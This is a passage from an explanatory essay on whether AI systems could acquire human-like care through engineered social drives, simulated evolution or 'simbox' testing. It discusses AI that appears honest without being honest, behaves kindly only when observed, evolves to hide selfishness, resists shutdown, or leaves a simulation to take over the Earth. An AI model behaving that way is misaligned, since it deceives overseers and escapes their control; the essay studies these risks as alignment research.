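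Sympathy Reward by itself could have terrible results in a powerful AI. The AI might find that strapping people to tables and giving them heroin was the surest way to make them feel good. They would object beforehand, but the reward would depend on how they felt once the drug was working. The AI might also replace people with something that could feel more pleasure from the same resources.

Approval Reward discourages this plan because the people on the tables would have hated it. An AI that cared what they thought of it would be ashamed to carry out the plan, and might take pride in respecting their wishes even when they chose something less pleasant. It would also have the usual faults of people who want approval, such as flattery. It is unclear whether its restraint would survive once nobody could catch or punish it.

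Byrnes argues that a workable strength for the sympathy drive should exist. If the drive is very strong, the AI forces pleasure on everyone, and if it is very weak, it has no effect, so somewhere in between it should matter without overriding everything else. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength. There may not be one, because sympathy strong enough to make an AI cure diseases might already be strong enough to make it ignore a patient's refusal of treatment.

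The AI might also reach the same end without doing anything that people disapproved of at the time. It could gradually encourage them to value pleasure more and independence less, until they asked for the drug themselves. Byrnes replies that an AI that took pride in respecting people could foresee what its behaviour was leading to and object to it. He still thinks the plan could fail this way.

Developers would also have to influence what the AI was proud of. People can become proud wine experts because they admire someone who loves wine, or because they love wine themselves and come to admire others who do. Byrnes thinks that relying on an admired person is riskier for an AI, because that person would sometimes approve when the AI wasn't being honest, so it could learn to appear honest instead of being honest. He would rather make the AI strongly dislike confusion and enjoy understanding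 things, and hope that this led it to take pride in explaining them truthfully. He bases this partly on his own temperament, and he is unsure how the process works even in people.

### Who would count?

For any of this to protect people, the AI's sympathy has to respond to people and not to too much else. Byrnes worries that an AI might care about too few beings and be as indifferent to some humans as most humans are to bacteria, or care about too many and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

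Innate detectors do not fully determine whom even humans care about. They reliably make people care about their families and not about bacteria, but people disagree about bees, and someone may start caring about bees because their friends do. Sympathy for someone in pain is also unpleasant, so people are rewarded for looking away or deciding that the person does not really matter. An AI with the same drive could reduce its distress in the same way, without helping anybody.

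An AI that cared too widely could be just as dangerous for people. Suppose that its sympathy responded to anything with a smiling face and a cheerful voice. It would be easy to make far more simulated faces than the roughly eight billion people alive, and easier to keep those faces looking happy. An AI that added up everyone's apparent happiness could end up devoting nearly all its resources to the simulated faces.

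Byrnes thinks conventional machine learning could provide good detectors for human faces and speech, and he would tune the AI to care about humans in particular. Animals would then do well to the extent that people wanted them to. This avoids some mistakes, but it relies on humans to care about animals even when that requires sacrifice, which they have often failed to do.

### What to copy, and when to install it

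Byrnes does not want developers to copy human drives wholesale. Those drives have only operated in creatures with human bodies who grew up in human cultures at human speed, so they might lead to different behaviour in an AI. People also have drives that nobody would want in a powerful AI. He thinks, for instance, that humans enjoy being feared, and he sees no use for this in an AI.

Developers could apparently remove spite just by keeping *F* positive in the formula above, so that the AI never enjoyed anyone's pain. The AI could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim. However, it might fail to recognise spite in others, because on Byrnes's theory people use their own feelings to recognise other people's. He suggests that developers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the AI to identify emotions.

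In 2017, David Jilk, Randall O'Reilly and other colleagues proposed building innate drives into an AI before raising it in a loving family, because the drives would make it respond to its upbringing. Jilk's later essay *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* argues that no formula could capture human interests. It recommends an AI that resembles a human mind throughout and grows up much as a child does, in a caring environment. Installing the drives first would answer the detached-lever objection if developers knew which drives to install.

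Jilk and colleagues also suggested that drives to interact with others may be essential for developing intelligence. If they are right, companies would have a commercial reason to install at least some social drives. Byrnes disagrees that these drives are essential, partly because the sociopaths he has known understood language and other people well. He allows that an AI may need a drive to pay attention to humans early in training, since otherwise it might study the shapes of clouds instead. This drive would not make an AI kind, because paying attention to people is also useful for swindling them.

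### Experiments with artificial needs and sympathy

Nobody has tested Byrnes's full circuit in an AI. Some researchers have used simulated evolution to search for reward functions, while others have hand-coded simple social drives and watched what agents learned.

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (2024) trained pairs of agents that each had to keep an internal energy level within a healthy range. In the basic task, one agent had food, which it could eat or pass to a partner that had no other supply. In some runs, the agent with food could observe its partner's energy level. In others, the partner's condition also affected its own, so it was worse off when its partner was hungry. Across three simple environments, the agent learned to help only when its partner's condition affected its own, not when it could merely see that its partner was starving.

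A small calculation shows why observing the partner was not enough. Let an agent be 1 unit short of food and its partner 3 units short, and let the agent's discomfort be

*D* = 1² + *k* × 3²,

where *k* is the strength of the coupling. Eating one unit reduces *D* by 1. Giving the unit away reduces the partner's shortage from 3 to 2, and so reduces *D* by *k*(9 − 4) = 5*k*. The agent does better by giving whenever *k* is greater than 0.2. If *k* is zero, more accurate information about the partner makes no difference.

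These experiments involved only two agents, a few possible actions and a single kind of need, and the agents could not deceive or drug their partners. The experiments also bypassed the symbol grounding problem. The partner's hunger was already a number in the program, so the researchers could connect it directly to the other agent, but no such number exists for Tom's broken leg.

Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) gave agents in groups of five a dislike of inequality. Each agent lost reward in proportion to how far others were ahead of it, which resembles envy, or how far it was ahead of others, which resembles guilt. In one game, apples grew only if some agents stopped collecting them to clean a river, and guilt helped the group by making agents more willing to clean. In another, apples stopped growing back if agents picked too many, and envy helped because envious agents punished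 greedy ones. A developer who removed every unpleasant drive might therefore remove one that kept greed in check. These were simple games, though, and an AI might restrain greedy agents for better reasons than envy.

Cannell's idea of empowering others has also been tested on a small scale. Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques (2022) rewarded an agent for increasing the number of situations that another agent could reach, without telling it what the other agent wanted. It learned to help, for example by opening doors, and in three small environments it did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate. A reward like this gives an AI no reason to drug people and strap them to tables, because that would reduce the situations they could reach. But it treats every option as worth having, even dangerous ones such as a toddler being able to reach the cellar stairs.

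Work with language models has come a little closer to using learned concepts. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) described needs to the models in words and asked them to keep several quantities within healthy limits over many steps. The models evidently understood the task and often managed it for a while, but then drifted into increasing one quantity without limit, so describing a need to them did not give them a dependable drive to meet it.

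Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained language models so that their internal activity was more similar when they processed statements about themselves and about others. They then tested the models with a story in which a burglar wants to know which of two rooms contains the more valuable object. One model, Mistral 7B, misled him 73.6 per cent of the time before this training and 17.2 per cent after. The method works on representations the model has learned for itself, which Yoshida and Man's method did not have to do. But a model that had merely begun to confuse itself with the burglar would also direct him to the right room, and most kind people would mislead him.

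## Could the selection pressures of human evolution be re-run in simulation?

Evolution produced human drives, including whatever makes people care about someone else's broken leg, without a designer who understood how they work. This suggests that developers could avoid writing a reward function by hand if they built a simulated world with the right selection pressures, let agents live, reproduce and die in it, and kept the agents that evolved. They would need to understand the selection pressures but not the resulting drives.

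### Two designs

*Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* (Kwa, 2022) describes the more literal design. With unlimited computing power and a perfect record of the past, developers could simulate human evolution exactly and get humans. They have neither, so Kwa would begin by listing the features of human evolution that matter for values, such as a brain architecture that depends on genes, the ability to learn what others think by questioning them, and pair bonds that allow romantic love. Developers would then build training environments with as many of these features as they could. As the agents approached human ability, developers might breed from those with the most human-like values. Finally, the agents would become superintelligent, leave the simulation and take over the Earth before anyone builds a worse AI.

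Kwa calls this a successor species and doesn't expect it to share human values exactly. He supposes that ordinary alignment work will probably fail, and that a future run by humanlike aliens might be about half as good, by human standards, as one run by an aligned AI. If ordinary alignment succeeds with probability *p* and the successor plan with probability *q*, the plan has the higher expected value when 0.5*q* > *p*. With *p* = 0.1, *q* must exceed 0.2. After about 25 hours of thinking, Kwa puts the chance that the plan is a good idea at under 20 per cent.

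A commenter on *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* objected that this comparison uses two standards. The plan counts as a success if it produces something no worse than a hot-tempered alien, whereas ordinary alignment has to produce an AI that closely shares human values. Ordinary alignment would also have a much better chance if it were judged by the lower standard, and *p* would rise.

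*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* also proposes raising agents in simulated societies, but human judges would decide which designs to develop further. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, later ones might resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be fantasy worlds where magic replaces technology. An agent would start by seeking power for itself, because doing so is a good way to learn. If its design worked, it would come to serve others' goals as it matured, through the proxy matching that Cannell proposes.

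Panels of people would watch each agent in situations where its choices mattered to others and score its altruism. Developers could then train simpler AI systems to predict the scores. The agents would never receive the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. Cannell would also keep computers and modern knowledge out of these worlds, so the agents would have little chance of discovering or escaping the simulation.

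In the hardest test, at the end of a world, the agent that has acquired the greatest magical powers must either revive and empower all the others, at the cost of its own life, or rule alone forever. Developers could also revive the losers, show them how several worlds had turned out and ask which they would rather live in. Cannell worries that an agent who believed in divine judgement might choose the generous option to earn a place in heaven, so he would give these worlds religions that promise no reward for altruism.

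Peter McCluskey's *Blog post review* sees promise in such tests but doubts that developers could afford worlds large enough for them. A small village might reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but not how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a world with few resources might also seem less ambitious than it would be in the real world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful search may find a design that meets its formal criterion but lacks the property its makers wanted. Suppose that judges test 1,000 designs, of which 10 are truly altruistic and always pass. If 5 per cent of the other 990 pass for some other reason, about 50 of the 60 designs that pass are not altruistic. A second test would remove most of those 50 if they had passed the first by luck. But an agent that helps because helping usually benefits it could pass every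 test in worlds where helping does benefit it. Cannell's final choice is valuable mainly because it removes that motive.

### Which rewards does selection produce?

Researchers have evolved reward functions on a small scale since at least 1991. Ackley and Littman (1991) gave each simulated creature two neural networks. One evaluated how good the creature's situation was, and its inherited weights stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned from the first, treating a rise in the evaluation as a reward and a fall as a punishment. The researchers didn't specify that food was good, but creatures whose inherited evaluations led them away from food tended to starve. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than those that did only one. Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

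In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested many reward functions without simulating breeding. They let an agent learn from each one for a lifetime and measured its fitness. In one small world, fitness depended only on how long the agent went without being hungry, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Agents did best with a reward function that also made thirst unpleasant. In another world, fitness depended only on how many meals the agent ate, and boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life and contained food in the second. The best reward function there encouraged something like play by making it rewarding in itself to open boxes, so the agent had already practised by the time the food appeared.

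*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates agents that inherit a reward function from a parent, learn from it while searching for food, and reproduce or die according to their age and energy. No central procedure compares the agents. Rewards for eating evolved to be positive. Rewards for movement evolved to be slightly negative in some agents and strongly positive in others, even though moving too much wasted energy. Since selection for survival did not produce a single value for the movement reward, it might allow far more variation in a drive as complicated as compassion.

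None of these experiments was about caring for others. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, came closer, using the two apple games in which Hughes and colleagues had tested a hand-coded dislike of inequality. They kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each game, which lasted 1,000 steps. An agent's reward was

*r*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ + *u*(*f*₁, …, *f*₅),

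where *e*ᵢ is what the agent itself earned. It got 1 for each apple, paid 1 to fine another agent, and lost 50 if another agent fined it. Each *f*ⱼ is a running total of what agent *j* earned recently, in which older earnings gradually fade. The function *u* is a small neural network with evolved weights, so agents could come to enjoy one another's success or resent it.

| Social reward | How the researchers chose partners | Result |
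|---|---|---|
| None | At random | About 0 in the river-cleaning game, 400 in the harvesting game |
| Each agent has its own, selected by that agent's earnings | At random | No improvement in the first game, moderate improvement in the second |
| Each agent has its own, selected by that agent's earnings | Cooperative agents play together | High earnings in both |
| All five agents share one, selected by the group's earnings | At random | High earnings in both |

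When each agent had its own social reward and met partners at random, evolution mostly made the rewards selfish. Cooperation emerged when cooperative agents mainly met one another, or when selection acted on whole groups. Under group selection, all five players had the same reward network, so selection could not favor a network for making one player exploit another. These players resemble the cloned robots of Waibel and colleagues, which shared food when their relatedness was high enough.

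The evolved drives also differed between the games. In the river-cleaning game, agents only needed to find other agents' earnings rewarding. The harvesting game produced a more complicated network with two parts of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues think this may have helped stop others from picking too many apples. If changing the rules for growing apples can change the social drive, a rough copy of the ancestral environment could produce a kind of concern rather different from the human one.

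The researchers also made the problem easier than it was in human evolution. Agents could see one another's earnings directly instead of inferring them from facial expressions, and they passed on learned skills as well as reward weights.

### Selection among language models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used language models as agents, so they didn't have to evolve intelligence from nothing. Each society had 12 agents running on the same model. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource and was told to finish with as much as possible. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one could give any amount to the other, who received double. No two agents met twice, so nobody could repay a gift directly. But the giver could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given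 in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

After the game, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own versions and joined the next game. This continued for ten generations, and the researchers ran five societies for each model.

The three models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The same selection pressure affected them differently. Average wealth grew substantially in three of the five Claude societies and declined in all five GPT-4o societies, while several Gemini societies became more generous and then collapsed. Small initial differences may also have mattered. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of what they had in the three successful Claude societies, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two.

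A further experiment let agents spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a partner's. People often cooperate more when they can punish free-riders, and Claude societies became richer with this option. Gemini societies became poorer, because their agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for Claude. Adding a feature of human societies to a simulation therefore may not have the effect it has among people.

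Selection here changed only a sentence or so of advice. The models' weights stayed fixed, so selection could not give them new drives. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent's strategy began with a gift of 62 per cent, then used a weighted average of earlier gifts, with a separate formula for anyone who had recently given less than 24 per cent. This is an effective way to encourage generosity, but it is more like a set of formal rules than affection.

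Language-model agents can also act to preserve themselves without any selection in the experiment. Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) put such agents in a simulated world where they used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack one another. They often shared when food was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the attack rate exceeded 80 per cent in the strongest models. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal zone, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent. The models probably learned this behaviour from human writing. That makes it hard to study selection with them, since they start with a great deal of information about how people behave when food runs short.

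Neither Wang and colleagues nor Vallinder and Hughes tested whether their agents would help anyone outside the group they were selected with. The apple-pickers always played with members of their own population, and the language models interacted only with copies of the same model. No person took part in either experiment. Efferson and colleagues did include outsiders in their evolutionary models, and the agents that evolved were stingy towards them.

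One commenter on Kwa's proposal thinks that basic cooperative values may need much less than simulated evolution, because many of them could emerge from repeated games in which everyone can gain. The commenter makes an exception for concern about weaker creatures, and suggests a game in which each player might be a human in one round and an animal in the next. Suppose that helping an animal takes 1 point from the human and gives the animal 3, and that players spend half their rounds in each role. If everyone helps, each player gains an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point per round. But a player who never helps while everyone else does gains 1.5, so random roles alone would not be enough. As in the apple games, helpers would also need to meet mainly other helpers, or selection would have to act on whole groups.

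### What would it cost?

Simulating evolution from the first nervous systems would take an enormous amount of computing. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in a draft report that used biological comparisons to forecast AI progress, estimated about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. That is roughly what 10²¹ tiny animals would perform if each nervous system did 10⁴ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Bostrom had earlier given a wide range in *Superintelligence*, equivalent to 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

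The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2025 with a published figure, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The gap is

10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴.

If training runs kept growing fivefold every year, close to their recent pace, they would close the 2 × 10¹⁴-fold gap in ln(2 × 10¹⁴)/ln 5 ≈ 20 years. But much of that growth comes from companies spending more each year. If spending stayed the same and chips delivered 40 per cent more computing per dollar each year, closing the gap would take about 98 years.

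One complete run might also fail. Bostrom points out that everyone who wonders how easily evolution produces intelligence lives on a planet where it did so, however rare such planets are. Similarly, people know that one history produced creatures with human values, but not how many similar histories would have produced something else.

Kwa expects developers to cut the compute required by several orders of magnitude, because natural evolution was inefficient in ways they could fix. Humans take about 20 years to grow up, but simulated newborns could receive memories directly. Humans also have bodies about 50 times as heavy as their brains, and an isolated population needs more than 500 members to avoid inbreeding. Developers might even replace evolution with something like gradient descent.

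Some of these shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by less than they seem to. Cotra's estimate covers only the computation done by nervous systems, so leaving out the body would not lower it, and simulating the surroundings would add to the total. Childhood may also matter for values. If raising infants so helpless that they needed several caregivers helped make people kind, then agents given an adult's memories at birth would lack part of what the simulation was supposed to copy.

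Starting later in evolution would save far more computation. Simulating 100,000 individuals for six million years, beginning with the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, would take about 2 × 10³⁴ operations if each brain did 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is one five-millionth of Cotra's figure but still 40 million times the largest run of 2025. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, it would take 11 years to reach that size. Another of Kwa's commenters thinks that starting from chimpanzees could well lead to values fairly similar to ours, and that starting from the first RNA would make this much harder. But developers don't have a starting brain to load into the simulation, because nobody can yet describe a chimpanzee's brain in enough detail, let alone that of an extinct ancestor.

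The same commenter doubts that much of the idea would remain after the shortcuts. Once developers replace evolution with gradient descent, childhood with downloaded memories, and the savanna with a video game, they are basically training a network to do things that seem nice and hoping that this works. That might still work, but human history would no longer be much evidence that it would.

Cannell avoids most of this computation because he doesn't want to repeat evolution. He thinks the simulated world would need little computation compared with the minds in it, especially if the program worked out details only where an agent was looking, as some video games do. Developers already make many exploratory training runs before they settle on a design. If they made these in simboxes, he argues, they would need only one additional run outside, which would add 5 per cent to the computation used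 for 20 exploratory runs.

That figure assumes that a simbox run can replace an ordinary exploratory run. A company developing an AI to write software would learn little about its progress from a simulated medieval village with magic. *Blog post review* also points out that evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the genetic nudges behind altruism, so developers might need a prohibitive number of simboxes to find their own by trial and error. Cannell plans to run hundreds of agents cheaply by having them share most of their memories and skills, which would make it harder to test many different sets of instincts. A commenter on the review added that the test agent needs intelligent, humanlike companions, and it is unclear where developers would get them before the project had succeeded.

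### Would selection make the agents selfish?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would tend to make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain that he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems could meet all three, since companies build many versions, keep the successful ones and base new models on them. In nature, selection usually favours self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, while altruism evolves only under special conditions. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and countries to have a similar effect on AI.

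Boudry and Friederich reply that breeding dogs also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. An owner may not let a dog that bites people have puppies. Similarly, companies decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard, and they can select against signs of selfishness. AI development also differs from blind selection because innovations pass between unrelated systems and engineers make large, deliberate changes.

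This reply doesn't help the literal version of the proposal, because in a faithful copy of human evolution the agents would compete to survive and reproduce, with no breeder choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a truly Darwinian contest between AI systems could produce ones that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They mention a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight over a factory and the winners reproduce. Human evolution was less brutal, since it also favored parental care, friendship and trustworthiness. But those pressures produced jealousy and revenge along with kindness, and developers who copied them should expect the same mix in their AIs.

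Kwa would return to deliberate breeding for the last few generations, selecting for caution, concern for a wide range of creatures and willingness to cooperate with humans. He thinks that, in an optimistic case, this could apply as much selection as turned wolves into dogs, which he estimates at thousands of bits. Keeping the better half of a generation provides one bit, so 1,000 bits would take 1,000 generations. Keeping only one agent in 1,000 provides about 10 bits, which would still mean about 100 generations. Kwa hopes that deception will not be a major problem if the breeding is brief, but breeding on this scale might not be brief.

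Selection against selfishness also depends on detecting it. Suppose that a selfish variant leaves 5 per cent more copies than the others in each generation, and that developers find and delete a share *d* of them before they reproduce. The variant spreads whenever

1.05 × (1 − *d*) > 1,

which means whenever developers catch fewer than about 4.8 per cent. If they caught none, a variant that started as one in 1,000 would make up half the population after 142 generations. A modest rate of detection is enough to stop it, but any variant that is better at hiding will face a lower *d*.

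Boudry and Friederich consider the worry about deception partly circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They also say no one has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and responding. But concealment can evolve without intent. Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller (2009) evolved robots that competed for food and could emit blue light. Light near the food helped rivals find it, so the robots soon evolved to emit less of it there, though they were far too simple to scheme. A population repeatedly tested for kindness could likewise become better at passing the tests without becoming kinder.

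Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. Breeders have deliberately produced fighting dogs. They have also produced poisonous potatoes by accident, partly because they could not see how genes led to traits. Developers have a similar problem seeing how neural networks produce behavior. They would have more control than nature did, but they would not always control the trait they meant to select.

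### Would cheaper rivals win?

A developer who re-ran even part of human evolution would be competing with companies that skipped it. Kwa says that if his plan needed three times as much computing as an AI with no human-like values, developers might be able to coordinate around it, but perhaps not if it needed 1,000 times as much. Shortcuts would have to reduce Cotra's figure by a factor of 200 billion to bring it down to even 1,000 times the computing used in the largest training run of 2025. One commenter who otherwise liked the proposal expected this problem to make it irrelevant.

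McCluskey has a similar doubt about simboxes. Evolution probably found an efficient way to train intelligent animals with the environments it had, but AI developers have other environments to use. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of existing text, and nobody has to simulate the lives of the people who wrote it. An agent that starts in a low-technology world must either learn much more slowly or receive that knowledge later, when the agent might change in ways that the simbox did not test. McCluskey thinks simboxes will fail by default, either because they cost too much to compete or because developers release an AI after too little testing.

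Competition can favour safer products over cheaper ones. Boudry and Friederich point to air travel, which became safer as airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, governments regulated it and crashes ruined reputations. If customers and regulators demanded evidence of altruism from AI systems, every company might have to pay for simbox tests. This is more plausible for Cannell's plan than for an evolutionary simulation that costs millions of times as much as ordinary training, if his estimate of one additional run is anywhere near right.

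Success in the simulation might not last after release either. A commenter on Kwa's plan pointed out that the evolved agents could later build or turn themselves into AI systems without social instincts, if those systems competed better. Kwa had anticipated this objection, arguing that the agents would already be superintelligent, so if they could not solve that problem, humans could not have either. This may be true, but the humans would have handed over control and would still be at risk.

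### What about the simulated creatures?

A faithful copy of the ancestral environment would include a great deal of suffering if its inhabitants could feel anything. In many past populations, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Predators, hunger, disease and violence helped shape human drives, and selection requires some individuals to leave fewer descendants than others. Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for serious wrongs done to minds inside a computer, and thought that evolving human-like minds would make mind crime on a massive scale hard to avoid.

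Nobody knows whether the simulated creatures would be conscious, and people disagree about how much their lives would matter. But developers who ruled out consciousness would be in an odd position, because they would be trying to make minds as humanlike as they could while assuming that those minds lacked the feature that makes harming a human wrong.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell accepts that people would owe something to the agents they created, but thinks these obligations should not outweigh the danger of human extinction. He suggests that developers might avoid some pain or fake it. They could also store every agent of moral worth and revive it later. Storage would cost perhaps $100 a year per agent at current prices. He estimates that an efficient future computer could run a human-like mind on 10 watts, or about $10 of electricity a year. At that price, running 100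 billion revived agents would cost about $1 trillion a year.

A later life might compensate an agent for an early death, but it would not undo what happened before. It would also require far more storage in a simulation that began with 10²¹ worm-like animals, if those counted too. Evolution depends on which agents reproduce, so developers could do some of the selection without killing anyone, by declining to copy an agent's reward function and letting the agent live on elsewhere.

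Removing pain itself is harder to reconcile with the simulation's purpose. If Byrnes is right that sympathy draws on a person's own experience of pain, agents that had never felt pain might be unable to sympathise with others who were in pain. Cannell's shortcut of copying circuits from one generation of agents into the next might mean that only the first few agents had to suffer.

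## Do differences in architecture and training break the analogy?

Byrnes's account of Ana's sympathy depends on her having been hurt herself, and on Tom's pain being much like hers. An AI raised alongside them might never have had a leg, or any signal that worked for it as pain does for people. Alephwyr's respondent said an AI could go through human evolution and still want totally different things because of its architecture and training, but did not say which differences mattered. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are more specific.

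### A shortcut between similar brains

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at how empathy arose. In their account, our ancestors competed in groups and needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but these primates had very similar ones, so each could imagine itself in another's position and use its own reaction as a prediction. This imagined reaction was not fully separate from the animal's own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real history was more complicated.

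A network can't take the same shortcut, because it doesn't start with a brain like ours. It has to learn about people as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to robot arms. Biological arms have soft skin and blood because evolution could easily build them that way. Someone who had seen only biological arms might expect every arm to need these features, but a metal arm with a motor works without them. An AI might likewise predict people and work with them without feeling anything on their behalf.

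Soares makes the argument more general in *Niceness is unnatural*. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making alliances easier. A reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could easily read, could have made alliances easier too. Even minds that adopt some of their partners' goals could differ in how much they adopt, how long they stay patient and which kinds of cheating they notice. An AI that differed from us in these details might not be kind in any sense people would recognise. Soares therefore expects that an AI with a different architecture could respond very differently to the same incentives.

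He also thinks that small differences could grow once an AI reflected on itself. Suppose it notices that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed something similar might decide to care about distant people too, but the AI might treat its kindness as an inconsistency and remove it.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to culture. They think the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God helped end most slavery, and they doubt that every possible history would have led people to the same moral view. They argue that history had its effects because of how it interacted with "our exact brain makeup". Another species would have reacted differently to each event, which would have changed the events that followed.

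This compounding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to re-run human history. It matters less for an AI raised in today's culture, which would inherit the results of that history without repeating it, though the AI might still react to them in its own way. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained on artificial problems and human text, but they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about beings like us. So in their view, a social history helps, but not nearly enough to rely on.

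### Three rules that earn the same reward

Two learners with different inductive biases could learn different values from the same experience. For example, developers might raise an agent in a simulated village where it earns 1 point each time it helps a companion in need. The companions all look like the agent, and other villagers are always watching. The agent could earn every point by following any of three rules: "help others", "help those who resemble me" or "help when observed".

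Let *P*(*h*) be the weight that a learner gives to rule *h* before training, and *P*(*D*|*h*) the probability of the rewards *D* if that rule is correct. An ideal learner ends with

*P*(*h*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*h*)*P*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*D*|*h*′)*P*(*h*′).

All three rules predict the rewards perfectly, so *P*(*D*|*h*) is 1 for each. If these are the only possible rules, then *P*(*h*|*D*) = *P*(*h*). A learner that starts with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keeps them however many more episodes it sees, and so does one that starts with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A network's architecture and learning algorithm have an effect similar to these starting weights because they make some patterns easier to learn than others, although networks don't choose from an explicit list of rules.

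The first learner will mostly follow "help others" and the second "help when observed". They part ways when they leave the village.

| Who needs help | Is anyone watching? | "Help others" | "Help those who resemble me" | "Help when observed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar agent | Yes | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A similar agent | No | Helps | Helps | Doesn't help |
| A human | Yes | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps |
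| A human | No | Helps | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

More varied training would distinguish between the rules. Suppose ten features of the village never change. The agent could make its help depend on any combination of them, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules fit the training. If developers remove one feature and still reward helping, they rule out the half of the rules that require it. Ten such episodes, one for each feature, would leave only "help others".

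However, developers would have to know which ten features to remove, and one of them, the reward system's ability to detect help, is very hard to remove. Even to reward an agent for helping in secret, a person or program has to detect that it helped. No amount of training by reward would therefore rule out "help when the reward system can detect it". Human children face the same ambiguity, and the preference for insiders in Papua New Guinea suggests that they don't all settle on "help others" either.

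### Equally good models that behave differently

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification, meaning that several models can meet a training objective equally well and still behave differently in new conditions. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes how underspecification in medical imaging often appears as differences between training runs of one system that differ only in the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training.

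Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured the effect in speech recognition. They trained the same system six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, from identical starting weights. On new audiobook recordings, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who chose the run that did best on audiobooks, the usual test, would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice.

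The seed mainly affected the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training, a technique called dropout. When Ginjala and colleagues disabled dropout, 78 per cent of the variation remained in their main measure of fairness between ethnic groups. They suspect the order of the recordings caused this remaining variation, but they could not rule out small differences in how the hardware did its calculations.

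The runs varied more after 460 hours of clean recordings than after 100, and training three times on the same recordings didn't make them more alike. Adding 500 hours of more difficult speech did reduce the variation on most measures. This fits the toy case, where variety matters more than repetition, but the researchers could not separate the two statistically. Recognising speech is also very different from caring about people, but if the order of the recordings can change a network's behaviour this much, developers who matched both the architecture and the environment could still get different values by chance.

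Language models trained with different seeds are often similar. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst seeds differed by 0.061 on average, with a median of 0.020. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four models, although one part of it developed differently in two of them. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), models learned to interpret ambiguous words at similar rates, but the components most responsible for this were in different layers. Such differences in location would be a problem for anyone who wanted to connect a drive to a fixed place in the network.

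*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models throughout training. The predictions became more alike, then less alike. Those of larger models then slowly became more alike again, and did so faster the larger the model, but those of smaller models never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones. If the situations that test an agent's kindness are rare in training, models might agree least in those situations.

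All these comparisons keep the architecture fixed. *SSA* (2025), by contrast, compares ordinary transformers with simplified ones that have only attention layers, the parts that combine information from different positions in the input. Both kinds learned to continue a straight-line function from a few examples, and both made large errors when the lines were much steeper than in training. The two architectures shared a bias that a person would not have had, since a person would have seen a straight line and extended it.

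### Could an AI care without a human-like brain?

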